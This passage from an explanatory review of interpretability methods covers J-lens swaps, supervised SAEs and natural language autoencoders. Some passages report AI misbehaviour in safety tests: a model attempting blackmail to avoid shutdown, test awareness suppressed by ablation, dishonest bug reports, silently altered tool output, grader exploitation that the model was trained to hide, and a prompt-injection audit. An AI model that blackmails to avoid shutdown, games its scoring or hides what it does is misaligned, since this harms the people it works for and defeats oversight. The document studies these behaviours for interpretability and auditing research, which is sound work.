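3. Ablate each feature where it is active, and compare the change in the named token's score with the changes for equally common tokens. Repeat this with unaligned features of similar strength.
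4. Train another dictionary with random vectors in place of the token embeddings, attach a token to each vector at random, and repeat the first three steps.

The last step matters most, because the anchor loss would probably align features closely with random vectors too. Names taken from random vectors would be meaningless, so VASAE's names would have to do clearly better than them in the second and third steps to count as informative.

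The same experiment could compare different anchors. Zhang and colleagues leave anchors based on the unembedding matrix to future work, and J-lens vectors are another candidate. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that each J-lens vector is a mixture of directions in the earlier activation. A direction gets more weight if its average effect on the final activation is strong and points towards the token's unembedding row. Features anchored to these vectors would have names based on average effects on the output, and such names may be more useful in later layers.

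### Names from labelled examples

Other researchers choose the names before training and use labelled data to assign a feature to each. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on questions about invented people. Their SAE had 10,000 ordinary features and one reserved feature for each of six kinds of fact, including birth date, employer and university. After ordinary SAE training, they added three terms to the loss. The first matched each labelled question to its reserved feature, the second discouraged correlations between reserved and ordinary features, and the third trained the reserved features to help predict the answer.

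At layer 6, the right reserved feature was the most active one on every test question with familiar wording and on 91% of those with new wording. Yang and colleagues then tested whether they could change the model's answer by adding the direction of a different reserved feature. For example, when they added the "university" direction to a question about someone's date of birth, the model answered "Wesleyan University". In 84.7% of these swaps (94.8% according to the paper's abstract), the model gave the correct fact about that person for the added feature. At five times the strength, only 23% of swaps succeeded.

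The ablations show that a feature can be readable without controlling the output. Without the term that discourages correlations, the right feature was still the most active on 69% of newly worded questions, but fewer than 5% of swaps succeeded.

The reconstruction error at layer 6 was about 1,100 times the error at layer 0, where the reserved features barely worked. Activations differ between layers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the error came from the supervision. Yang and colleagues note that their training imposed the match between features and facts, so the match may not reflect how GPT-2 organises the information.

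In *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) found that an existing SAE for Llama 3 spread concepts such as toxicity and writing style over several features. The best single feature detected a concept with 75% accuracy, and when they removed it, the next best still reached 70%. Their method, G-SAE, reserves a feature for each concept and trains its activation to match labels on the training texts. They report that this isolates concepts better and allows more effective steering with less damage to the text.

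Researchers have applied similar supervision to images. *Concept-SAE* (2025) ties parts of its code to predefined visual concepts, and *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) uses predefined concepts to edit the prompts of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5.

*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) needs no labelled examples. It looks up a vector for the current token in a table and adds it to the reconstruction. Each vector in the table is labelled with its token from the start, but the learned features remain unlabelled.

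The main language-model methods compare as follows:

| Method | Source of names | Reconstruction | Causal test of the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| VASAE | Nearest token embedding | Equal to a standard SAE | None |
| Fixed decoder | The token embeddings themselves | Very poor | None |
| AlignSAE | Six kinds of fact, with labelled questions | Much larger error at layer 6 than at layer 0 | 84.7% of swaps succeeded |
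| G-SAE | Labelled texts for each concept | One of the two training objectives | Steering |

The supervised methods have better causal evidence for their feature names, but a researcher has to list the concepts and collect examples before training. In AlignSAE, six features get names this way, and the other 10,000 still need labels.

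## What interventions on vocabulary-labelled directions show

If the direction labelled "ant" stands for ants in a model's computation, replacing the "spider" direction with it should make the model answer a question about spiders as though it were about ants. This is a harder test than asking whether the label suits the text, because the label is used to predict the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues didn't run such a test on VASAE's names, but Gurnee and colleagues ran many on J-lens vectors in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

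### Exchanging two concepts

For a swap, a researcher needs to know how much of each direction the activation contains. Two separate dot products don't give the right amounts, because J-lens vectors overlap and each dot product also picks up part of the other concept. Gurnee and colleagues instead look for the two amounts that together come closest to rebuilding the activation. They put the two J-lens vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix V and calculate

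c = V†h

Here h is the activation, V† is the pseudoinverse of V (the matrix that solves this fitting problem), and c holds the two amounts. They then exchange the amounts, which they write as σ(c), and add the resulting difference to the activation:

new activation = h + V(σ(c) − c)

In a three-dimensional example, let the direction labelled "spider" be (1, 0, 0), the direction labelled "ant" be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation be (4.6, 0.8, 5).

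- The dot products are 4.6 for "spider" and 3.4 for "ant". As amounts they would be far too large, since 4.6 × "spider" + 3.4 × "ant" is (6.64, 2.72, 0).
- The pseudoinverse gives c = (4, 1), because 4 × "spider" + 1 × "ant" is (4.6, 0.8, 0).
- Exchanging the amounts gives (1, 4), so the change is −3 × "spider" + 3 × "ant" = (−1.2, 2.4, 0).
- The new activation is (3.4, 3.2, 5).

The dot products are now 3.4 for "spider" and 4.6 for "ant", the reverse of what they were. The third coordinate lies outside the plane of the two directions and is still 5.

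A swap barely changes an activation that contains similar amounts of both concepts. With c = (1.2, 1), for example, each amount would change by only 0.2. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores a concept, because the two amounts may have been nearly equal.

Gurnee and colleagues sometimes double the change. In the example, that would leave −2 units of "spider" and 7 of "ant", and 7 is more than the activation originally contained of either. A double-strength swap is closer to steering and is weaker evidence of what the model does without intervention.

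### Steps the model never writes down

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction at every token position, the most likely answer became 6. Neither animal's name appears in the prompt or the answer.

Swaps can also change a plan. Claude followed the line "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. After "fight" was swapped for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the swap affected how Claude led up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme.

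In another case the label and the answer were in different languages. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Claude answered with the Chinese for "big", while the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese for "long".

Gurnee and colleagues tested this more systematically on 50 factual prompts that each need one unstated intermediate step. They replaced the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category and counted the swap as a success if the model's most likely answer became the one that fitted the new concept. The swap succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These are good results, because an edit that merely confused the model would rarely make that particular answer the most likely, but the swap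 still failed in 30% to 46% of trials.

On all three models, swaps along J-lens vectors changed the answer as intended substantially more often than swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions.

### One swap, sixteen questions

If a model looks up "France" in the same place for every question, a single edit there should change its answers to many questions. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with countries, months, animals and number words. They wrote four kinds of question for each category, such as a country's capital or continent, and made the same swap for every kind. Each category had four members, which gives 12 ordered pairs to swap, so the 16 kinds of question produced 192 trials.

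The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 cases (40%) at normal strength and in 101 at double strength. Results at normal strength varied widely by category. The swap succeeded in 42 of 48 cases for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, and none of 48 for number words.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents only the category with the best results. When the direction for "China" replaced the one for "France", Claude gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese, the continent as Asia and the currency as the yuan. These results show that one direction, named in advance, has the expected effect on several computations. Anthropic also argues that if each question had its own stored copy of the country, only one answer at most could have changed. That doesn't follow, because several copies could all overlap with the direction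 for "France".

Most failures occurred where the original concept was weak. Gurnee and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the unaltered activations and the concept's J-lens vector, and found that it predicted success well. Countries had the highest similarity and number words the lowest. This is partly because exchanging two small amounts makes a small change. The model may also handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match the number tokens.

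### Removing named directions

A simpler intervention is to project one J-lens vector out of the activation and see how much the model's predictions change. Gurnee and colleagues measured the change by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. If the model gives two answers probabilities of 90% and 10% before the ablation and 50% each afterwards, the divergence is about 0.37.

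On multi-step facts, removing the J-lens vector for the intermediate concept caused about twice as much divergence as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction for the same word. This shows that J-lens directions have more influence on the output, but not that their effects match their labels, since any disruption increases divergence. The swaps are better evidence that the effects match the labels.

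Ablating the directions for a group of related words can test a specific explanation of the model's behaviour. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and finds material it could use to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. Early in the prompt, the J-lens shows "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 such words and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model still refused in most runs, usually on ethical grounds. The baseline runs had no ablation, so some of the change could come from general damage to the model, although the near disappearance of remarks about testing is what we would expect if the labels are accurate.

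A later experiment has a better control. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on its principles when someone interrupted its work. Even when nobody interrupted it, its dishonesty score on reports about invented software bugs then fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 J-lens vectors with names such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the score to 0.22. The same ablation left the original model at 0.25, so the ablation undid most of the training's effect without making the model more dishonest in general. The result was less clear on a second test of deception, because the ablation also made the original model worse.

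### The part inside the J-space and the part outside

These experiments show that J-lens vectors can change the output, but other directions for the same concepts might work just as well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built concept vectors without the lens and divided each into two parts.

To get a vector for rugby, for example, they recorded Claude's activation just before it answered "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then approximated this vector with a nonnegative sum of 16 J-lens vectors. The sum was the J-space part, and the remainder was everything it missed. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

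The researchers tested the J-space parts and the remainders separately in a test of verbal report. Claude had to think of a sport and then name it, and the researchers swapped its choice for another sport. The new sport was among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space parts, in 5% when they swapped the remainders, and in 88% when they swapped the raw J-lens vectors.

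The researchers had rescaled all these changes to the same size. A part with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the whole vector's length, while the remainder has about 97%. Giving them equal length therefore makes the J-space part almost four times as long, relative to the remainder, as it was in the original vector. So the test shows that the J-space part has more effect per unit of length, but not how much each part contributes in an ordinary run.

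The second test involved reasoning. For each unspoken intermediate concept, such as China, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations from prompts that implied it in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average over all the intermediates. This time they used 25 J-lens vectors, which held roughly 10–15% of the variance. These are the success rates over 90 prompts:

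| What they swapped | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Raw J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part clamped | 6% |

Altering the remainder alone still changed 28% of the answers, so it probably plays some role. But its effect might pass through the J-space, if later layers use the altered remainder to recompute the concept and write it there. Clamping tests this by holding the concept's J-lens amounts at their values from an unaltered run, so that the new concept can't enter the J-space. Clamping cut the share of changed answers to 6%, which suggests that most of the remainder's effect does pass through the J-space.

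Clamping also reduced the remainder's 5% success in the sports test to zero, but that result is much less informative. The clamp covered every layer, and in the last few layers the J-lens vector for "Rugby" is almost the same as the token's row in the unembedding matrix. Holding the amount of that vector fixed there nearly fixes the score for "Rugby", so Claude could hardly have named it. The reasoning test is less affected by this problem because its answer is a different word from the clamped concept, although some of the 25 clamped vectors may have names close to the answer.

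### Tasks that bypass the J-space

With the Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" also changed the word for "hello" from "Hola" to "Bonjour" and the country's old currency from the peseta to the franc. Claude still continued in Spanish and still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern across eight passages, and the language's name was about equally readable in every task.

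They made these swaps at the question's tokens, so Claude could still use the Spanish words in the passage. This fits the proposed explanation that a model can continue a text from its many cues without using a direction that names the language.

Line wrapping gave a different kind of negative result. Claude can continue a passage with line breaks in roughly the right places, so it must track line length, but no number tokens appear in the J-lens while it does this. Swapping the forties for the sixties at every position left the line breaks where they were, as expected when there were no numbers to exchange. Of the two experiments, only the language one therefore shows a concept that is readable but that the task doesn't use.

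The J-lens showed numbers when the question required them. When asked for the length of a line, Claude answered 46 before the swap and 65 after it. When asked only for the first letter of the number, it answered F before the swap and S after it. The J-lens showed numbers at more positions in the second task, although Claude never wrote one.

To see which other abilities depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token position over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens to avoid blocking the answer directly. Anthropic describes this as deleting the J-space entirely, but that is an overstatement because the ablation removes only ten vectors at each position and doesn't cover every layer.

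Even the heaviest version of the intervention hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment or finding an answer in a passage. Performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of the unaltered Haiku 4.5. On ordinary text, the model kept most of its predictions but lost some that required it to infer context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

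Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic and flexible processing. But Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't need the J-space, and scores on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, also fell below Haiku's. The tasks also differ in whether the prompt already contains the answer, which it usually does for multiple choice and text extraction but usually doesn't for trivia and translation. Removing directions that promote words might simply make it harder to produce words that aren't in the prompt.

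Results on mathematics problems are evidence against that simpler explanation. The ablation did much less damage when Claude wrote out its working than when it answered directly, even though writing out the working takes many more words. We would expect this if the J-space holds intermediate results that the model can instead write down.

Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They also suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space. That would make "automatic tasks don't use the J-space" true by definition, so testing the claim requires a separate way to decide which tasks are automatic.

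The J-space also leaves out most of the computation even in tasks that use it, which is unsurprising because it explains at most 10% of the activations' variance. When Gurnee and colleagues drew attribution graphs with J-lens vectors as the nodes, most of the influence on the answer came through the unlabelled remainder of the activations. They describe these graphs as much less complete than those made from sparse dictionaries. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate result 21 appeared as a node, but swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect on the answer. The first addition seems to take place outside the J-space, and only its result enters.

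### The circularity objection

J-lens vectors are, by definition, directions that make the model more likely to produce particular tokens, so it is unsurprising that changing them changes which tokens the model produces.

Much of this objection holds for verbal reports. When Claude had silently chosen soccer, swapping the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction made it name rugby instead. Anthropic argues that this edit would have done nothing if the J-space were a "mere scoreboard" recording a decision made elsewhere. But a direction picked because it promotes the word "Rugby" will tend to promote that word wherever the model keeps its decision.

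The spider experiment is harder to dismiss because the direction is labelled with an animal but the output is a number. A critic would have to claim that the "ant" vector contains some of the direction for "6", so that swapping it in also adds the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues reply by swapping either the intermediate concepts or the answers at different ranges of layers, and comparing the depths at which the swaps take effect. They reason that if swapping "spider" for "ant" worked only through a hidden answer, it should take effect at the same depth as swapping "8" for "6". In Sonnet 4.5's successful trials, the swap of the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier.

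This reply is weaker than it looks because the size of a swap depends on what the activation already contains. Suppose the "ant" vector contains a little "6", and that midway through the model the activation contains plenty of "spider" but no "8" or "6" yet. Swapping the animals there adds a lot of "ant" and some "6" with it, while swapping the answers does nothing because both amounts are near zero. The animal swap would then act earlier even though the critic was right. It would be fairer to add a fixed amount of "6" at each depth and find where this begins to change the answer.

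An arithmetic example is better evidence against the critic's objection. To compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 = 49, Sonnet 4.5 passes through 21 and 42. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced 42 with 63, the most likely answer became 70 (63 + 7). When they replaced 21 with 63, it became 133 (63 × 2 + 7). A hidden answer in the vector for "63" can't easily explain both results, since the same number led to different answers depending on which step it replaced. The later steps must have operated on it. This is only one sum, but the swaps worked even though number words had failed in every normal-strength trial of the sixteen-question test.

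Removing a word's direction can also make the word more likely, which is hard to explain if the direction only pushes the model towards saying it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude sentences that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. In one task, Claude had to name the country described. In the other, it had to name a different country. Removing the "France" direction from layers 38 to 54 hardly affected the first task, but in the second it made Claude about five times as likely to say the implied word by mistake. Removing a different country's direction had a significantly smaller effect. Claude apparently needs the "France" direction in these earlier layers to identify the word to avoid. Removing it from layers 75 to 92 made the word less likely in both tasks, as expected if the direction there pushes Claude towards saying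 "France".

Circularity doesn't explain all the results, but it still affects the comparison between the J-space and the remainder. The mathematical analysis of the lens showed that a J-lens vector gives extra weight to directions that have a strong average effect on the final activation. The remainder is whatever those vectors leave out, so it is at a disadvantage in any test that measures changes in the output. The same bias applies to the finding that, in the middle layers, the next MLP amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. A stricter control would use directions that affect the final activation just as strongly but don't correspond to any token.

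### Outside commentary

The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small amount of selected information available to many specialised processes. Anthropic invited Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory's neuronal version, to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) call the swap "an experiment that remains a dream for neuroscientists". Dehaene and Naccache accept that the contrast between report and continuation closely parallels the one between conscious and unconscious processing in people.

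The commentators discussed the work with one of its authors over several rounds, and the paper changed partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is therefore an expert opinion on the parallel with the brain, not an independent check of the data. The same collection includes a commentary by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

One of their reservations that affects how to interpret a swap is that 25 active J-lens vectors are not necessarily 25 separate thoughts, as the "shark" readout suggested. Gurnee and colleagues later gave Claude lists of unrelated words and found only about six of the words in the J-lens at any moment across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. If a thought is spread over a cluster of related words, swapping one of them changes only part of the thought.

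Dehaene and colleagues also mention earlier work in which a model's description of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually added them. They suggest that what appears in the J-space may similarly differ from how the model computes. The sum whose first addition left no trace in the J-space is consistent with this.

### A test on an open Italian model

The outside tests of the J-lens described so far mostly checked what it could read. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) used the lens to intervene on Minerva-7B-Instruct, a 32-layer model trained from scratch on Italian and English text.

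They took 25 facts and gave Minerva a falsehood about each one, worded in five ways. Minerva went along with the falsehood most often, in 18 of the 25 cases, when the prompt took it for granted while asking about something else, as in the invented example "List some museums in Sydney, the capital of Australia." When the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, Minerva went along with it in one to four cases.

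In some cases where Minerva repeated the falsehood, the J-lens still ranked the correct word highly in the later middle layers. Davide and Collovà took 25 such cases and ablated the direction of the false word while the model wrote its answer. The correct answer returned in 11 of them. It never returned when they ablated a random direction, an unrelated word or the correct word itself. Two people checked the results without knowing which condition each answer came from.

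Removing "Sydney" predictably makes a model less likely to say "Sydney". But the ablation doesn't add "Canberra", so when the model then answers correctly, the answer must come from something else in the model. With only 25 cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 63%.

Davide and Collovà draw a stronger conclusion from a comparison with a linear probe. The probe distinguished true statements from false ones with 77% accuracy at layer 10, but ablating its direction restored none of the correct answers. They take this as proof that a model can represent the truth in a direction that has no influence on what it writes. The experiment can't show that, because removing a direction that represents truth wouldn't be expected to restore correct answers, whether or not the model uses that direction. The experiment also compares one general direction in an early layer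 with a different direction for each false word in layers 19 to 29.

The ablations' success doesn't depend on the Jacobian either. Davide and Collovà attribute the recoveries to directions from the J-lens or from the plain unembedding matrix, W_U. Layers 19 to 29 are at roughly 60–90% of Minerva's depth, about where the logit lens and the J-lens come to agree in Claude. For interventions that late in a model, the labelled directions in W_U may be good enough, with no need to build a J-lens.

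## What single-token labels leave out, and the human work that remains

When Claude Opus 4.5 searched the web during a safety audit, the auditing program gave it made-up results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Claude ignored these results in its reply. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the top J-lens tokens at one position inside the results included "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison".

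A prompt injection is text that someone plants in a model's input to manipulate the model. Each of the lens's directions belongs to one token, so "prompt" and "injection" are separate labels. A reader who knows the term will put them together, but on their own, "prompt" could refer to the user's message and "injection" to a vaccine.

A list of tokens also leaves out how the concepts relate. Suppose a readout contains "spider", "legs" and "eight". The model might be representing that a spider has eight legs, or it might be reading about eight spiders and their legs. It might also be rejecting somebody's claim about a spider. The sparse sum that defines the J-space gives each word a strength, but the strengths don't show whether "eight" refers to the legs or the spiders.

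### Where the two kinds of direction meet

SAE features aren't limited to the vocabulary, so one could represent prompt injections as a whole. However, few SAE features align with the J-space, and most of the others only do routine processing such as tracking syntax.

Gurnee and colleagues measured this alignment by kurtosis, a statistic that is large when a few values lie far from all the others. A decoder direction has a dot product with every J-lens vector, which gives one score per token. If s is a token's score and s̄ is the average score, then

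excess kurtosis = average of (s − s̄)⁴ / [average of (s − s̄)²]² − 3

Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, which makes it 0 for a normal distribution. In a hypothetical vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, a feature that scores 1 on one token and 0 on the rest has an excess kurtosis of about 995. If it scores 1 on ten tokens instead, the value is about 95. If the scores are spread evenly around the average and no token stands out, the value is near 0 or below.

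The formula ignores the sign of the scores, so a feature that points strongly away from one token gets as high a value as one that points equally strongly towards it, even though the J-space allows only positive strengths.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested how strongly the next MLP block amplifies each direction. They fed the direction into the block by itself, measured the length of the output, and divided it by the typical output length for random directions. This ratio is the direction's gain.

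The SAE features came from six bands of the dictionary ranked by kurtosis, from the top 1% down to the bottom half, with 2,000 features from each band. The top band had the highest gain, while the bottom half did little better than random directions. In the first layer where the J-lens shows readable concepts, the top band's gain was higher than that of the J-lens vectors. The top band also did best among the SAE features in a test of how well attention heads carry directions from one position to another.

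Gurnee and colleagues take the gain result as evidence that the J-lens only approximates the directions the model uses. They suggest that the best-aligned SAE features may come closer because they don't have to match single tokens. This is plausible, but another possible reason is that an SAE learns from activations at the layer in question, while a J-lens vector depends on an average over everything the later layers do, and that average is probably least accurate early in the model. The gain test also leaves out the rest of the activation, which can change how an MLP responds to a direction.

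Under either explanation, the two methods can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. If "injection" appears in a readout, a researcher could look for active SAE features whose decoder directions point towards the "injection" vector, then read the texts that activate those features. If the texts are about malicious web pages rather than vaccines, she has the phrase that was missing from the lens's readout.

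Kurtosis could also help her decide which features to label carefully. If the top 1% contains at least 2,000 features, the dictionary has at least 200,000. At two minutes per feature, labelling 2,000 by hand would take about 67 hours, compared with about 6,700 hours for all 200,000.

Researchers can't safely ignore low-kurtosis features. Claude tracks line length without any numbers appearing in the J-lens, so these features may be the only way to see some computations. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour could also bypass the J-space.

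### Directions for phrases

The simplest way to get a direction for a phrase is to add up the directions of its tokens. But addition ignores order, so "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same direction.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) briefly describes two extensions that Gurnee and colleagues themselves propose. Template Lens builds a direction for each concept in a list prepared in advance, so it can't find concepts missing from the list. Oracle Lens trains extra models to generate phrases and to turn phrases back into directions. It doesn't need a list, but it takes much more preparation.

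Gong and colleagues' own method, Concept Lens, avoids both the list and the extra models. One of their prompts asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity can trap light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unstated intermediate step is "black hole". At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth, which could just as well be the start of "black coffee". Concept Lens then works as follows:

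1. Take tokens from the J-lens ranking, including some from lower down, as possible first tokens of a phrase.
2. Show the model the original prompt, tell it that it will think of a concept starting with "black", and collect the likely completions.
3. Put each completion into a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember the concept and then mentions that Paris is the capital of France. Record the activations during the sentence about France and subtract the usual activations at those positions.
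4. Average the differences into one direction for the phrase, and convert it to the layer of the original activation.
5. Use the J-lens to estimate what this direction and the original activation each contribute to the final layer, and score the phrase by how closely the two results point the same way.

Step 3 works because the sentence about France is always the same, so any difference in its activations should come from the concept the model retains. Step 5 scores single tokens and phrases on the same scale and ranks them together. For the gravity prompt, "black hole" ranked first.

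To check whether step 3 preserves a concept's identity, Gong and colleagues used 500 words that are single tokens and therefore already have J-lens vectors. They split each word in two, such as "air" and "port", and built a direction from the pieces. This direction was closer to the original word's vector than to any of the other 499 in 98.0–99.8% of cases, depending on the model. Averaging the vectors of the two pieces achieved this in at most 66.8% of cases. This is a good result, but the models had presumably seen these words as single tokens throughout training. The same test can't be run on a phrase such as "black hole", because it has no vector of its own to compare with.

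The main test used 2,400 prompts, each involving an unstated intermediate concept several tokens long, on five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. A method succeeded if it ranked the concept in the top ten at any of the middle layers examined. On average, Template Lens succeeded on 21.7% of prompts. Concept Lens succeeded on 36.6% when it started from the J-lens and 54.5% when it started from the R-lens, another single-token method.

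Most failures occurred because the candidates did not include the correct phrase. When Gong and colleagues added it, it reached the top ten for 80.2–98.8% of prompts, compared with 23.1–61.9% for the complete method. A better way of proposing candidates could therefore improve the results considerably.

Scores of this kind can also hide a weakness in the proposal step. The model sees the original prompt, so it can produce "black hole" by solving the puzzle, whether or not the activation represents a black hole. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the concept correctly 89.9% of the time. Gong and colleagues partly guard against this by ignoring a completion's likelihood when scoring it. They also report that swapping the directions of two phrases moved the model's answers towards ones that fit the new phrase, which is better evidence that the directions match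 their names.

A phrase can express a relation that a list of tokens leaves out. In one pair of logic problems, one consistent and one self-contradictory, the model answered both times that Noor is the youngest. Concept Lens showed "youngest person" for the consistent problem and "contradiction between the statements" for the other.

Preparing Concept Lens for a new model takes only light calibration. Reading an activation takes longer than with the J-lens, because the model has to generate candidates and process each new one.

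### Descriptions in ordinary English

Natural language autoencoders produce whole descriptions instead of tokens or phrases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in May 2026. As Šekrst and Geld explain, these autoencoders replace an SAE's list of feature strengths with English text, and they have two parts:

- **The verbalizer** is a copy of the model under study. It receives the activation in the place where a token's embedding would normally go, and writes four or five short fragments about it.
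- **The reconstructor** is a second copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the fragments and tries to reproduce the activation.

Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstructor closely reproduces the original activation. This reward doesn't require readable English, so the two could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both on Claude-written summaries of the text before each activation, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that style.

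On three Claude models, the autoencoders' reconstructions captured about 60–80% of the variance in the activations, far more than the J-space does. However, each autoencoder covers only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The method also takes more memory and compute than a lens. For Llama-3.1-8B, a full copy and a copy with two-thirds of the layers would together have about 13 billion weights, roughly 800 times as many as the J-lens matrix for one layer. The verbalizer must generate text for every activation it describes, both in training and in use, while the J-lens needs two matrix multiplications.

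Natural language autoencoders can be worth the extra resources they require. In an auditing exercise, an AI agent had to find out why a model behaved as it did. The model's developers had trained it to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. Using a natural language autoencoder, the agent found the cause without seeing the training data, which earlier auditors using SAEs had not managed to do.

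But the verbalizer is a language model, and it sometimes invents details. A reader can check its claims about the input against the text, but not its claims about the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed individual claims about the text from the descriptions and found that reconstruction worsened more when the removed claim was true than when it was false, though the effect was noisy. The rate of invented details stayed flat during training, so better reconstruction didn't make the descriptions more accurate. Anthropic advises looking for themes that recur across descriptions rather than relying on any single claim.

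Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. In their hypothetical example, the description lists words on which a state is active, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and includes the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. If so, deleting the claim about bad news wouldn't affect the score, and replacing it with a false purpose would lower the score only if the new words moved the reconstruction further from the original activation.

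This is a convincing objection to using the reconstruction score as evidence for an explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't use it that way, since they supported each of their case studies with a separate method. In one, the description of an activation at a line break was that Claude planned to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered Claude with the difference between the two results. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

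Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are unavailable in the cases that matter most, because nobody has an independent record of a model's hidden goals. That seems too strong, since they also recommend testing explanations with the same edit-and-steer method, which requires a prediction about the model's behaviour rather than a record of its goals. The method can't show whether a state is a belief or, say, a representation of the instructions, because both might respond to steering in the same way. But interventions on J-lens vectors and SAE features have the same limit.

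### Working out what a list of words means

J-lens vectors come with their labels, but someone still has to interpret the readouts. Gurnee and colleagues report results for 25 layers of Claude, about 14 of which fall in the range where the lens works best. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore produces about 14,000 lists of top tokens in that range. Reading them at ten seconds each would take about 39 hours, and the next prompt would produce a new set. A researcher who uses the lens instead of an SAE avoids the one-time work of labelling each feature, but has more interpreting to do for each prompt.

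Some of this work is deciding which longer word or phrase a token begins. In the test where Claude could blackmail an executive, one readout contained "leverage", "black", "compromise" and "scandal". Gurnee and colleagues interpret "black" as the start of "blackmail", which is reasonable because Claude was reading emails about an affair. In Gong and colleagues' gravity prompt, "black" was the start of "black hole".

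Complete words can also mislead. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 silently replaced a tool's incorrect output with the right value. The J-lens showed "hiding" before the tool had returned anything. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the system prompt, which had described tool calls as private. A reader who saw only the list would probably have mistaken "hiding" for a sign of deception.

As with the "shark" readout, the words in a readout may not be separate thoughts. When Claude read a list of 80 words from one category, nearly all of them appeared in the J-lens after the first few items, including words Claude hadn't reached yet and so couldn't have remembered. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the words together represented the category. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals largely disappeared from the readout after a single colour.

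A researcher can also save time by skipping readouts that nobody can interpret, including nearly everything from the first third of the layers. This takes some judgement too, because an odd fragment in a later layer may be noise or the start of a longer word.

A language model could interpret the lists instead, and Gurnee and colleagues have tried the J-lens as part of an automated auditing system. But the model would be writing explanations from limited evidence, much as it does when it labels SAE features, and somebody would have to check them in a similar way.

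### Choosing the words for an experiment

Experiments on a broad concept need a list of tokens to represent it. To remove Claude's awareness of being tested, Gurnee and colleagues reviewed the tokens that appeared in the J-lens's top 20 anywhere in six versions of the blackmail scenario. They kept 28 that they thought unambiguously showed Claude considered the situation artificial.

These 28 tokens cover only about ten ideas. Four of the tokens are forms of "experiment", and "mock" appears both with and without a capital letter. About a third are fragments, such as "fict" and "hypoth". Some are less clear than the selection rule suggests, since "bench" can also mean a seat and "synth" can mean a musical instrument. The list includes "testing" but not "test".

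Choosing the tokens from the same six prompts is reasonable for an experiment on those prompts, but the list would be less suitable as a general detector, because a different scenario might bring up other words for the same suspicion. Two researchers could also choose different lists from the same readouts, so it would be useful to repeat the ablation with independently chosen lists.

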